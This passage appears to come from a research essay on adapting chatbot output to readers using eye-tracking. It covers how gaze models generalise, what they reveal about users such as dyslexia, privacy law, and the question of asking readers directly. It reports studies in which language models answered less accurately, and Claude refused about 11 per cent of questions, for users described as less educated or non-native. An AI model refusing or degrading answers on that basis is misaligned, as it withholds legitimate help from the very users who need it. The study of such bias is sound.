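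Both studies were small, and the researchers had told people what to concentrate on, so a long gaze mostly did mark what mattered to them. In ordinary use, someone reading without a task may spend just as long on a sentence they cannot follow. Eight of the ten people in the second study were non-native speakers. If one of them had kept rereading a hard sentence on a side issue, the heat map would have marked it as important. The summary would then have said more about it and kept much of its phrasing, because the prompt specified wording close to the original. A system meant to reduce difficulty should rephrase the sentence instead. Using a person's own gaze avoids applying somebody else's habits to them, but it doesn't show whether a long look means interest or trouble.

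### How well gaze models carry over to new readers

A system that adapts to its user has to work on texts nobody has read yet and, at first, for a user whose reading it has never recorded. EyeBench's *Predictive Modeling from Eye Movements in Reading* separates these problems with three tests: new readers on familiar texts, familiar readers on new texts, and new readers on new texts. It describes the second as "personalized reading of new content".

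Predicting eye movements carries over well to new people of the same kind. On CELER's native readers, one version of *Eyettention II* was off by 62.8 ms on new sentences, 63.2 ms on new readers and 65.1 ms when both were new. Predicting whether someone has understood a text is another matter. The results for SB-SAT, the recordings of people reading college-test passages, come from EyeBench's *SBSAT RC*, where guessing would score 50:

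| Test | Text alone | Best model using gaze |
|---|---|---|
| New readers, familiar texts | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| Familiar readers, new texts | 43.7 | 55.9 |
| Both new | 46.0 | 56.1 |

When the passages were familiar, knowing which questions people tend to get wrong helped more than any recording of the reader. On new passages, gaze helped slightly, but no more for familiar readers than for new ones. The margins of error are around five points, so a small benefit from knowing the reader could have been missed. The models also had no label for who was reading, and giving each reader a vector might work better. On OneStop, Lee and colleagues' small model scored 52.0 when both reader and text were new, and the score varied by seven points between parts of the data.

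Some of the online workers in Chang and colleagues' study read the response steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read it at all. Yet adding labels for the five most active users to the preference classifier either made no difference or lowered accuracy, so the researchers left the labels out. Five users is a small sample, and the gaze and mouse features may already have contained the information the labels would have added. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a preference model mainly needs information about who is reading.

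### Small groups and mixed ones

Splitting readers into groups quickly uses up the available data. Grouping them by 12 first languages, three levels of English, dyslexia or not, and expert or novice gives 144 groups. Thirty readers in each would make 4,320 people, but EyeBench's six datasets contain 1,510, and 1,098 of those belong to a single collection of non-native readers. Reich, Deng and colleagues (2024) generated simulated readers for CopCo's groups, but simulated readers cannot fill the gap because they only repeat what the recorded readers did.

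Readers within a group also differ. People with dyslexia vary in accuracy, speed and severity, so a predictor trained on all of them together could fit each one little better than a general predictor does. Results from Scozzaro and colleagues suggest that this problem arises even in narrow groups. Their readers were native speakers at one university, yet a predictor improved when it learned from the 20 most similar readers instead of everyone.

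Supporters of personal signals can use this as an argument in their favour. Matching readers by behaviour needs no categories, so a Spanish-speaking engineer with dyslexia can be matched without a laboratory first recording thirty similar people. But readers can behave alike for different reasons. Readers with dyslexia and learners of English both make many long fixations but seem to differ in how much they rely on context, so matching by fixation counts and durations could group them together and lead to the wrong kind of help. Including each person's responses to rare words and to unexpected words would reduce this risk but require more recordings.

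### What a system learns about its user

Anything in gaze that helps to fit a text to someone also says something about them. For dyslexia, EyeBench's *CopCo TYP* shows how much a model can tell from a single passage. Guessing would again score 50:

| Test | Reading speed alone | Best model using gaze |
|---|---|---|
| New readers, familiar texts | 60.7 | 85.3 |
| Familiar readers, new texts | 56.2 | 91.5 |
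| Both new | 50.9 | 74.9 |

The high score for familiar readers is partly misleading as a measure of detection. A model that has already seen a person's other recordings, labelled with the diagnosis, can score well by recognising that person's habits. The bottom row is the relevant one for a user's first conversation with a chatbot, but it is based on only 57 readers.

At that level of accuracy, most of the people a system flagged would not have dyslexia. The same model was right 65.6 per cent of the time when both groups counted equally. If it were equally accurate for both groups and screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had dyslexia, it would correctly flag about 66 of them and wrongly flag about 310 of the other 900. Only about one in six of the people it flagged would have dyslexia. But anyone who uses a service daily supplies far more than one passage, so errors should become less common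 as recordings accumulate.

Other traits are harder to predict from gaze. Among the 1,098 non-native readers, the best model was typically off by 10.1 points when predicting a reader's score on a 100-point vocabulary test, compared with 12.5 without any information about the reader. According to EyeBench, the best model for telling experts from novices on PoTeC scored 64.5, and reading speed alone scored 60.4. Gaze may also reveal a reader's purpose. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) combines the outputs of 12 models to predict whether someone is looking for particular information or reading normally. Reading speed alone helps with this prediction, because people on average read faster when they are looking for information.

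European law treats some of these inferences as sensitive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. It therefore very probably covers gaze recordings that a company uses to infer dyslexia. How well someone speaks English is personal data, but it is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive facts.

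Biometric rules are less straightforward. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Säuberli and colleagues describe eye-tracking data as biometric and accept that identifying people from such data is technically possible, though they think it would take disproportionate effort with their published recordings. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, covering data about people's physical or behavioural characteristics whether or not the data can identify anyone. It lists systems as high-risk if they sort people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data, unless the sorting is a technically necessary part of another service. A reading assistant that labels users as dyslexic comes close to that description. One that stores only a vector of reading habits is harder to classify, even though a simple model might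 recover the diagnosis from the vector.

Keeping the recordings on the user's device, as Ding and colleagues propose for smart glasses, would reduce the risk. The model by Lee and colleagues is small and fast enough to make this feasible. Its weights take up 166 kilobytes, and it processes a passage in 1.4 ms on one core of a laptop processor. But if the chatbot runs in a data centre, the request for shorter words and more frequent headings still has to leave the device. A company that receives the same request from the same person every day could infer that the person has difficulty reading.

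### Worse answers for people the model has labelled

A language model given information about its user may change more than the wording of its answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions with short biographies of invented users. Accuracy fell when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Claude refused to answer nearly 11 per cent of the questions for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography. Reusens and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from 124 real people and found that answers to non-native speakers got worse when the model had information that the user was not a native speaker.

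Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves in late 2026. A developer who plans to give a model a label such as "non-native reader" can easily repeat the test by asking the same questions with and without the label and comparing the accuracy, refusals and content of the answers.

Gaze-guided generation keeps the predictor separate from the language model, so a developer can fit the predictor to a reader with dyslexia without passing the diagnosis to the language model. This would prevent the model from acting on a stereotype, but the score could still favour easier content. For example, "Take one tablet a day" is quicker to read than "Take one tablet a day, unless you also take warfarin", so a score based on predicted reading time could favour the version that leaves out the exception.

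Losing content is more serious when the reader has not asked for a simpler text, because they have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A pharmacist with dyslexia may want more white space but no technical terms removed. If a system infers the dyslexia and gives her the version for beginners, it treats slow decoding as a lack of knowledge. She may also find this insulting, with good reason. All 310 people wrongly flagged in the example above would get simpler texts for no reason.

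Readers who have tried both automatic and on-demand simplification tend to prefer having control. Rello and colleagues found that readers with dyslexia did better when they could call up synonyms than when the software replaced words for them. In Alonzo and colleagues' (2020) comparison of automatic and on-demand replacement of difficult words, deaf and hard-of-hearing adults saw a benefit in simpler words, but preferred to decide when to use them and to see which words had changed.

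### Asking the reader

A chatbot can also ask readers what they want. A reader can type "Short words, but keep the medical terms" in a few seconds, and the instruction applies to every later answer. It also includes a distinction that no eye tracker has been shown to make. Asking requires no camera, reveals only what the user chooses to reveal, and works even when a group has only one reader. GazeSummary's participants had both options and mostly ranked the prompt first, even though it was more work.

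Developers' guidelines give some support both to asking readers what they need and to inferring it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, recommends widely understood language over unexplained jargon in a section headed "Be clear and direct". Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should help people "on their own terms and from their own perspective", interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", and attend to standards the user has not stated. A developer could cite the last point in favour of using reading signals, since users tend not to mention that they find long sentences difficult. But it is hard to learn from people's eye fixations how they want to be helped, and what counts as widely understood language differs between a cardiologist and a patient.

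Asking readers has weaknesses. People often don't know what makes a text hard for them, and a learner who misreads an idiom cannot report the misunderstanding. Some won't want to admit to a difficulty, and others will set a preference once and never revisit it as their English improves. Frequent questions are also annoying. The system could use gaze to decide when to ask. If someone has gone back to the same sentence three times, it could offer an example or a plainer wording and leave the answer as it is unless they accept. If the guess is wrong, the reader only has to glance at an offer they don't need, and every reply shows whether they were rereading out of difficulty or interest.
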